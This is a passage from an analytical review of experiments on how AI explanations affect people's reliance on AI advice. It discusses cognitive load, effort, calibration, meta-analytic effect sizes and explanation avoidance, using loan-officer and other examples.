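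Better-calibrated confidence accounted for an estimated 23% of the increase in delegation among the estate agents (8% to 38%). Greater trust in the AI accounted for 31% but did not explain why agents became better at choosing what to delegate. Trust may therefore increase reliance on an AI in general, while an accurate view of their own ability helps people rely on it in the right cases.

The 23% estimate is less certain than the effect of the explanations themselves. The method used to calculate it requires a variable that affects delegation only by changing confidence. The randomised explanations cannot meet this condition on their own because they may also affect delegation directly, so the estimate depends on something else in the calculation meeting it.

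Cognitive load could also be part of this process. According to the theory behind these experiments, people judge how well they are doing partly by how easy the task feels. An officer who finds a file hard might therefore feel less confident and so rely on the AI. Researchers would have to measure both load and confidence to find out whether they are steps in one process or competing explanations.

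The evidence that trust and responsibility lead to overreliance comes mainly from Matschak and colleagues' experiment with car prices. Both were associated with more switches from a right answer to the AI's wrong one, but neither predicted switches from a wrong answer to a right one. If these relationships are causal, trust and responsibility increase overreliance without helping people correct their own mistakes.

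But the link from explanations to these attitudes is weak. The path coefficient from explanations to perceived transparency was 0.192, and the total effect of transparency on accepted errors was 0.173, so the effect of explanations on accepted errors through transparency is only 0.192 × 0.173 = 0.033. The direction of influence is also uncertain. The researchers rejected an alternative model in which trust and responsibility affect each other because it fitted slightly worse, but the difference in fit was only 1.3, and statisticians usually treat a difference below 2 on this measure as negligible.

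People may also rely on their intuition about the task. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Chen, Liao and colleagues asked people to think aloud while they used AI predictions with feature-based or example-based explanations. Participants drew on intuition about the right answer, which features should matter and the AI's limits, and any of these could lead them to overrule the AI. Feature-based explanations increased overreliance, while example-based ones helped people and the AI do better together than either did alone.

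This suggests that an explanation's content matters as well as how demanding it is. An officer who sees that the model relied on income and account balance may find those factors sensible and accept a wrong prediction, however easy the chart was to read. Asking people to think aloud is a good way to discover such reasoning, but it cannot measure how much of the effect is due to intuition.

### Does relying on AI reduce effort?

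Reliance could also reduce effort, because a person who hands work to an AI has less left to do. In two relevant experiments, people asked language-model assistants for help with a task instead of judging a prediction, so reliance meant using the assistant's work.

In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), Bergh, Vassar and their co-authors gave computing students three programming tasks of increasing difficulty. Of the 55 students in the analysis, 29 could use ChatGPT and 26 could use Google without its AI features. After each task, the students rated their mental effort and the task's difficulty from 1 to 9. The averages below come from the researchers' statistical model.

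| Task | Effort, ChatGPT | Effort, web search | Difficulty, ChatGPT | Difficulty, web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 2 | 3.9 | 5.2 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 5.2 | 4.2 | 4.9 |

Effort rose significantly less with ChatGPT (p = 0.047 after correction for multiple tests), while the change in rated difficulty did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers interpret this to mean that students with ChatGPT noticed the tasks getting harder but did not work correspondingly harder. However, difficulty ratings also rose less with ChatGPT. The gap between the groups was about half as large as for effort, and an experiment with 55 students could easily miss a difference that small. Pupil measurements showed no significant difference between the groups, and too much heart-rate data was missing for it to be useful.

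The experiment gives reasonable evidence that access to an AI assistant can lower reported effort. It does not show how effort changes with the degree of reliance, because the students chose how to use ChatGPT. Fifteen pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT to check or debug it. Skill might influence both this choice and the effort a student reports, so a difference in effort between the two groups could reflect skill rather than reliance.

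Students with ChatGPT also finished faster, in 16 minutes on average compared with 24 for the others, but Bergh and Vassar did not adjust their results for time. They explain that ChatGPT itself changed how long students worked, so adjusting for time would have removed part of the effect they wanted to measure. Wolczynski and colleagues did adjust for how long people took after seeing the advice. Abstention could have affected that time, and a burdened person may well take longer, so the adjustment may have distorted their estimate of abstention's effect through burden.

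### Can reliance fall without more reported effort?

In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) did not find that getting people to rely less on an AI made them report more effort, as would be expected if people rely on AI to avoid effort. In the experiment, 704 people practised fraction problems and then took a test without AI. Most had an assistant that offered guidance by default and gave a full answer only on request. After each practice problem, some participants read short feedback about how they had used the assistant and what this meant for their practice.

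The feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47, interval 0.22 to 1.00) and raised the odds of answering a test question correctly (odds ratio 1.51, interval 0.98 to 2.33). Both results were significant only under the planned one-sided tests, so the evidence is moderate. Reported effort during practice did not differ significantly, averaging 7.24 out of 9 with feedback and 7.55 with the assistant alone.

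So reliance can fall without a detectable rise in reported effort. Buçinca and colleagues' forcing functions also reduced overreliance while ratings of difficulty hardly changed. But neither result shows that people did no extra work. With feedback, requests for full answers fell only from 18% to 13% of problems. If people rated a problem they handed over as 1 and a problem they solved as 8, average effort would rise by only 0.05 × 7 = 0.35 points. A more realistic gap between the ratings would make the expected rise smaller, and the data are compatible with a rise of up to 0.20.

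The wording of the question also matters. Maier and colleagues asked how much mental effort the problems "required", which is closer to measuring the demands of the task than the effort participants made. Someone who got every answer from the assistant could truthfully say the problems required a lot. Participants without an assistant gave an average rating of 7.63, almost the same as those who had an assistant without feedback. Since having help barely changed the ratings, asking for slightly less help is unlikely to change them noticeably.

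This is a serious problem for research on mediation. If an explanation helped officers catch more errors only by leading them to check more files, but the rating scale missed the extra checking, the estimated indirect effect would be zero. The researcher would wrongly conclude that effort did not contribute to the improvement.

It is also unclear why the feedback worked. It was meant to help people reflect on their own thinking, but it did not detectably improve how well they predicted their test scores or how closely their confidence matched the accuracy of their answers. In the delegation experiments, explanations did improve calibration. The feedback may simply have reminded people that they were there to practise.

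### Varying explanations and load separately

A better experiment would randomly assign both cognitive load and explanations for each loan file. Loan officers could judge old applications whose outcomes are known. Each file would come with an AI prediction, and a fixed share of the predictions would be wrong. Officers would memorise one digit or six before seeing the file, then type the digits in after making their decision. They would earn money for recalling the digits so that they did not ignore them. Memorising the digits would take up working memory without changing the file, the prediction or the explanation.

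Suppose that, without explanations, officers accept 40% of wrong predictions while remembering one digit and 50% while remembering six, so each extra digit adds about 2 percentage points of overreliance. If explanations improve recall as much as removing two digits would, the memory they free should reduce overreliance by about 4 points. If the actual reduction is 10 points, lower cognitive load explains less than half of it, and the rest must come from something else, such as evidence in the explanation that exposes errors.

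The large difference in digits keeps the required sample size manageable. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 40% to 50%, researchers would need about 390 independent decisions on wrong predictions in each group. Detecting a 4-point fall from 40% directly would take about 2,300. Both numbers would be higher in practice because each officer would judge many files.

This calculation assumes that memorising digits causes the same kind of load as reading a file. Comparing the effect of explanations at the two levels of load in the experiment could partly test this. If explanations work by freeing memory, they should help more when officers hold six digits in mind. If they work by giving officers something to check, they may help less, because checking also needs memory.

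To separate effort from demand, researchers could also vary the bonus for a correct decision, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did with mazes. A larger bonus gives officers a reason to try harder without changing the file's complexity. The software could measure effort, for instance by recording whether the officer opens the applicant's payslips before deciding. If demand and effort have opposite effects, extra digits should lead officers to open fewer payslips and accept more errors, while a larger bonus should do the reverse. Researchers could also ask a random half of the officers to rate their load just before each decision. This would show how well the ratings track these changes and whether being asked makes people more careful.

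## Do explanations make reliance more appropriate overall?

A bank that adds explanations to its model wants loan officers to accept more of the right predictions and fewer of the wrong ones. On average, explanations make people's decisions slightly more accurate. But experiments that look at right and wrong predictions separately suggest that some of this gain comes from people accepting more predictions, both right and wrong.

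### Measuring who changed their mind

How often people agree with the AI does not show whether its advice changed their minds or whether any change was for the better.

In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two finer measures. Both require the person to give a first answer before seeing the advice:

- *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to right advice after a wrong first answer.
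- *Relative self-reliance* is how often people keep a right first answer when the advice is wrong.

Each is a percentage of the cases where it was possible, so someone who always chose correctly would score 100% on both.

In this example with invented numbers, an officer judges 100 old loan files. The officer's first answers and the AI's predictions are each right in 70 files. Both are right in 50 files and both are wrong in 10. Only the AI is right in 20 files, and only the officer is right in the other 20. The officer never changes an answer that matches the AI's prediction.

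| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Switches to right advice (20 chances) | 8 | 12 |
| Keeps a right answer against wrong advice (20 chances) | 12 | 8 |
| Relative AI reliance | 40% | 60% |
| Relative self-reliance | 60% | 40% |
| Final agreement with the AI | 76 files | 84 files |
| Correct decisions | 70 files | 70 files |

The explanation makes the officer more willing to switch to the AI's answer, whether or not it is right, so the two agree on eight more files. The officer corrects four more mistakes but also gives up four more correct answers, which leaves accuracy unchanged.

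Accuracy can also mislead, because it can rise even if the officer gets no better at telling good advice from bad. If the AI were right in 30 of the 40 disagreements instead of 20, the same changes in the two percentages would mean that the officer corrected six more mistakes and lost only two right answers, for a net gain of four correct decisions.

Tsuchiya and Baba's *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) used a procedure that allows these measures. Its 348 participants predicted people's incomes, reoffending or dating choices, saw advice from one or more AI models, and then answered again. People tended to overrely on the models when several all agreed, and the pressure to conform was lower when one model disagreed. All the advice came with explanations, so the experiment does not show what explanations add. Participants also had to read each explanation to pick out the features it mentioned,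 which a bank could not count on its officers to do.

The finer measures are fairly new and need a lot of data. If an AI is right 90% of the time and a person 80%, and their errors are unrelated, only about 8 decisions in 100 can be used to measure self-reliance. Raees and Papangelis searched the literature and found only 22 papers that measured appropriate reliance objectively, excluding studies that reported only accuracy, agreement or switching. Twenty of the 22 used novices. Interventions, including explanations, had a positive effect in seven papers, a negative effect in five and no clear effect in six.

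### What the meta-analyses found

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is a meta-analysis, which combines the results of many experiments into one estimate. It includes 33 studies from 27 articles, all of which measured how often people made the right decision in tasks with right and wrong answers.

| Comparison | Participants | Average effect (95% interval) | Heterogeneity (I²) |
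|---|---|---|---|
| AI with explanations, compared with no AI | 4,589 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 86% |
| AI with explanations, compared with AI alone | 7,706 | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) | 50% |

The effects are in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's accuracy varies. In a recent experiment by Mishra and colleagues, one standard deviation was 11.5 percentage points. On that scale, AI advice with an explanation improves accuracy by about 6 points over no AI, but only about 1 of those points comes from the explanation. I² is the share of the variation between results that is not due to chance differences between samples.

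The only earlier meta-analysis of this question, by Schemmer and colleagues in 2022, covered nine articles. It also found that explained advice helped compared with no AI, but that explanations added only a small, statistically non-significant benefit over the AI's advice alone. Haag's larger collection of studies makes a small effect easier to detect, but the effect is still small.

The benefit may be even smaller than 0.09. Haag rated each study's *risk of bias*, which is higher if, for example, researchers did not explain how they assigned people to groups or excluded participants afterwards. The average benefit over AI alone was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in low-risk studies and 0.28 (0.11 to 0.45) in high-risk studies. Without the high-risk studies, the overall benefit falls to 0.07 (−0.01 to 0.15), which is no longer statistically significant.

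The middle group, with some risk of bias, had an average benefit of 0.11. Haag calls this significant (p = 0.02), but the published interval of −0.04 to 0.25 includes zero, so one of the two figures must be wrong. The risk-of-bias rating was also lenient in one respect, because Haag classed studies as low-risk if their only problem was the lack of a published analysis plan.

Haag found no significant difference between types of explanation (p = 0.49):

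- Feature attributions: 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19)
- Examples: 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.27)
- Counterfactuals: −0.02 (−0.26 to 0.21)

These intervals are too wide to support the conclusion that the type of explanation "does not systematically affect" performance. By a rough calculation, the advantage of feature attributions over counterfactuals is 0.13, with an interval from about −0.12 to 0.38. The difference could therefore be several times as large as the average benefit of explanations. Haag interprets the result using cognitive fit theory, according to which the best type of explanation should depend on the task. Averaging over tasks would hide this.

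### Higher accuracy without better judgement

Haag measures accuracy, so the small benefit could come from better judgement or from accepting more advice, whether right or wrong. Mishra and colleagues' November 2026 experiment shows how to separate the two. They asked 240 people whether the asking prices of 16 used cars were reasonable or too high. Everyone received advice from OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, based on each car's photographs and specifications. Half also saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone. Independently of this, half saw written explanations.

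The AI was correct for 75% of the cars. The second-to-last column below is the share of correct advice that people accepted minus the share of incorrect advice they accepted, so it would grow if they became better at telling the two apart.

| Participants saw | Accepted right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Difference | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice | 67.8% | 56.2% | 11.6 points | 61.8% |
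| Overall and separate advice | 72.1% | 63.6% | 8.5 points | 63.1% |
| Overall advice, explained | 71.9% | 60.0% | 11.9 points | 63.9% |
| Overall and separate advice, all explained | 77.4% | 64.6% | 12.8 points | 66.9% |

From the first row to the last, accuracy rises by 5.1 points while the difference hardly changes. People did better mainly because they accepted more advice from an AI that was usually right. If the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time, the same changes in acceptance would have lowered their accuracy.

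Explanations alone had a somewhat better effect than separate advice. They raised accuracy by 2.9 points and acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6%. Rejection of wrong advice fell from 40.0% to 37.7%, a drop that could easily be due to chance, whereas with separate advice it fell from 41.9% to 35.8% (p = 0.04).

This fall came from cars on which the two separate assessments agreed, where the share of errors that people caught dropped from 37.5% to 25.0%. The researchers had chosen the cars so that the AI was equally accurate whether or not the assessments agreed, so agreement was no evidence that the advice was right. People may have treated two outputs from the same model as two independent opinions. Disagreement, which the researchers had expected to make people more cautious, had almost no effect.

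All four groups were less accurate than the AI, so the average participant would have done better by accepting every prediction. This is common, according to a review of 106 experiments cited by Mishra and colleagues, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. Participants in their own experiment did not answer before seeing the AI's prediction, so the two finer measures cannot be calculated.

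### Inspecting products and screening proposals

Some experiments have found much larger benefits than Haag's average. In *Explainable AI Improves Task Performance in Human-AI Collaboration*, Senoner and colleagues (2024) tested explanations with professionals. Factory workers looked for defects in electronic products, and radiologists looked for lung lesions in chest X-rays. Compared with the AI's prediction alone, heatmaps marking the suspicious area improved performance by 7.7 percentage points among the factory workers (3.3 to 12.0) and by 4.7 among the radiologists (1.1 to 8.3).

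In a field experiment on innovation proposals, written explanations did not help. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions by 228 evaluators, who screened 48 entries to a health competition run by MIT Solve, a platform that funds social ventures. Evaluators had either no AI, a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, or that recommendation with a written rationale.

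Rationales made evaluators more likely to follow the AI but did not improve their decisions compared with the recommendation alone. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), an earlier paper on the same experiment, reports that rationales led evaluators to follow the AI 12 percentage points more often on subjective criteria, which call for personal judgement. When the AI failed a proposal on objective criteria, which concern measurable facts, rationales made no significant difference.

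The papers differ on how explained advice compares with no AI. In the 2025 conference paper, evaluators did better with AI advice than without it, whether or not it came with a rationale. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes what seems to be a later version, in which only recommendations without a rationale improved decisions. Evaluators who saw rationales rejected more proposals that an expert panel thought should go forward. In both accounts, adding a rationale increased compliance but did not improve decisions beyond the recommendation alone.

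An earlier abstract, which Ethical Psychology reposted in August 2025, attributes this result to the high cognitive load of rapid screening. That is plausible, but the three conditions differed in the advice people saw, not in their workload. Evaluators who clicked more on the AI's objective reasons for failing a proposal were more likely to overrule the AI, especially when they saw a rationale. Closer reading may have exposed errors, or people who already disagreed may have looked for reasons to justify their view.

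The most likely reason the two studies' results differ is that a heatmap is easier to check than a written rationale. A factory worker can look at the marked spot and see whether there is a scratch. An evaluator who reads that a proposal lacks originality has nothing similar to inspect, and the benchmark is itself a panel's opinion. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification and the results of the maze experiments. Another difference is that a heatmap shows which part of the image influenced the model, while GPT-4's rationales give plausible reasons that may have little to do with how it arrived at its recommendation.

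Expertise probably matters too, because an experienced inspector knows what a real defect looks like. But it did not protect evaluators in the innovation experiment, where rationales affected the 72 experts and the 156 others in similar ways. The experts there were employees, sponsors or reviewers of MIT Solve, a looser standard than being a radiologist.

### When people leave the explanation unopened

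In most of these experiments, the explanation appeared automatically. Alex Chan's *Preference for Explainable AI* examines what happens when people can choose whether to see it. Participants acted as loan officers and decided which of two unemployed borrowers should receive a real $10,000 loan. An AI rated one borrower low-risk and the other high-risk. According to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Explanations on Mute*, which describes a December 2025 version of the paper, about 80% chose to see the prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation.

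Some participants earned a bonus if the loan was repaid. They were more likely than others to look at the prediction and more likely to avoid the explanation, especially if they knew it might involve race or gender. In one version of the experiment, the difference in avoidance was about 10 percentage points, but it almost disappeared when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones. Reading the explanation presumably took about as much effort either way, so saving effort cannot explain the difference. People seem to have avoided learning something that would make the profitable choice uncomfortable.

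When explanations revealed that a lending AI penalised borrowers who were women or not white, participants overruled its profit-maximising recommendation more often. The usual measures would count this as underreliance if the prediction was accurate, but a loan officer who refuses to act on such a prediction may be making a defensible choice. In these studies, "appropriate" reliance means reliance that leads to the most correct answers, regardless of whether the reasons for those answers are acceptable.

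In a second experiment, Chan removed the question of fairness. Participants saw a loan that the AI had labelled high-risk, possibly because of a two-year gap in the borrower's employment, and said how much they would pay to learn whether the gap was the reason. They then learned for free that the borrower had spent the gap earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants now knew that a label based on the gap was probably misleading. But the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when Chan led them through the reasoning, and then by 23.7%.

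This experiment also suggests why explanations help so little in many laboratory tasks. An explanation is most useful to someone who knows something the AI doesn't, such as why the borrower was out of work. Novices who see only the facts the AI used have little knowledge of their own to combine with the explanation. The factory workers and radiologists could draw on years of experience.

Chan's results matter for any conceptual model that starts with whether an explanation is available. If an unopened explanation has no effect, then:

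effect of offering an explanation = share of people who open it × average effect on those people

Suppose reading explanations raises officers' accuracy by 4 percentage points. If only 45% open them, average accuracy rises by 0.45 × 4 = 1.8 points. A model of how offering explanations affects cognitive load and reliance therefore needs to include whether people choose to open them. That choice depends on pay, what people fear the explanation will reveal, and how hard it is to read.

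The formula also does not replace measuring both parts. The people who open an explanation may benefit least from it, because they already check their decisions carefully. An experiment that shows everyone explanations could then overestimate or underestimate their effect at a bank where officers have to click to see them.

### What an average can hide

Haag's average of 0.09 reflects the mix of tasks, people and explanations that researchers happened to study. Opposite effects in different tasks could offset each other, but the average limits how large they can be. For example, if all comparisons had equal weight and explanations improved performance by 0.4 standard deviations in a third of them, the effect in the rest would have to average about −0.07.

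The variation between studies is therefore at least as informative as the average. A rough calculation from Haag's figures, which treats all comparisons as equally precise, suggests that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly range from a loss of about a third of a standard deviation to a gain of about half. If the accuracy of a bank's officers varies as much as that of Mishra and colleagues' participants, adding explanations could raise it by 6 percentage points or lower it by 4.

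Much of this variation comes from a few results. When Haag removed the five most unusual comparisons, the average stayed almost the same, at 0.10, but I² fell from 50% to 15%. Those five may be flukes or may come from the conditions in which explanations have a strong effect. It is unclear which, because too few studies reported the characteristics that might explain the difference, such as users' trust or knowledge of AI. Haag did not analyse task complexity or cognitive load, so the results are not evidence for or against that part of the conceptual model.

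Sorting the studies by complexity would help only a little, because studies with complex tasks may also use different explanations, participants and AI models, just as the maze and biography experiments differed in more than their difficulty. Researchers can avoid this problem by varying the conditions within one experiment, but they may still read too much into a striking contrast. SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes studies by Ruth Cohen, Sarit Kraus and colleagues in which people caught 16.2% of an AI's errors when it gave fluent explanations and 37.5% when it gave only its estimated chance of being right. In the first version of their paper, the researchers called this a "persuasion paradox". In a revised version, they reported that error recovery did not differ significantly between the four kinds of support they tested (p = 0.055), dropped the phrase,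 and concluded that "no single support strategy is universally effective".
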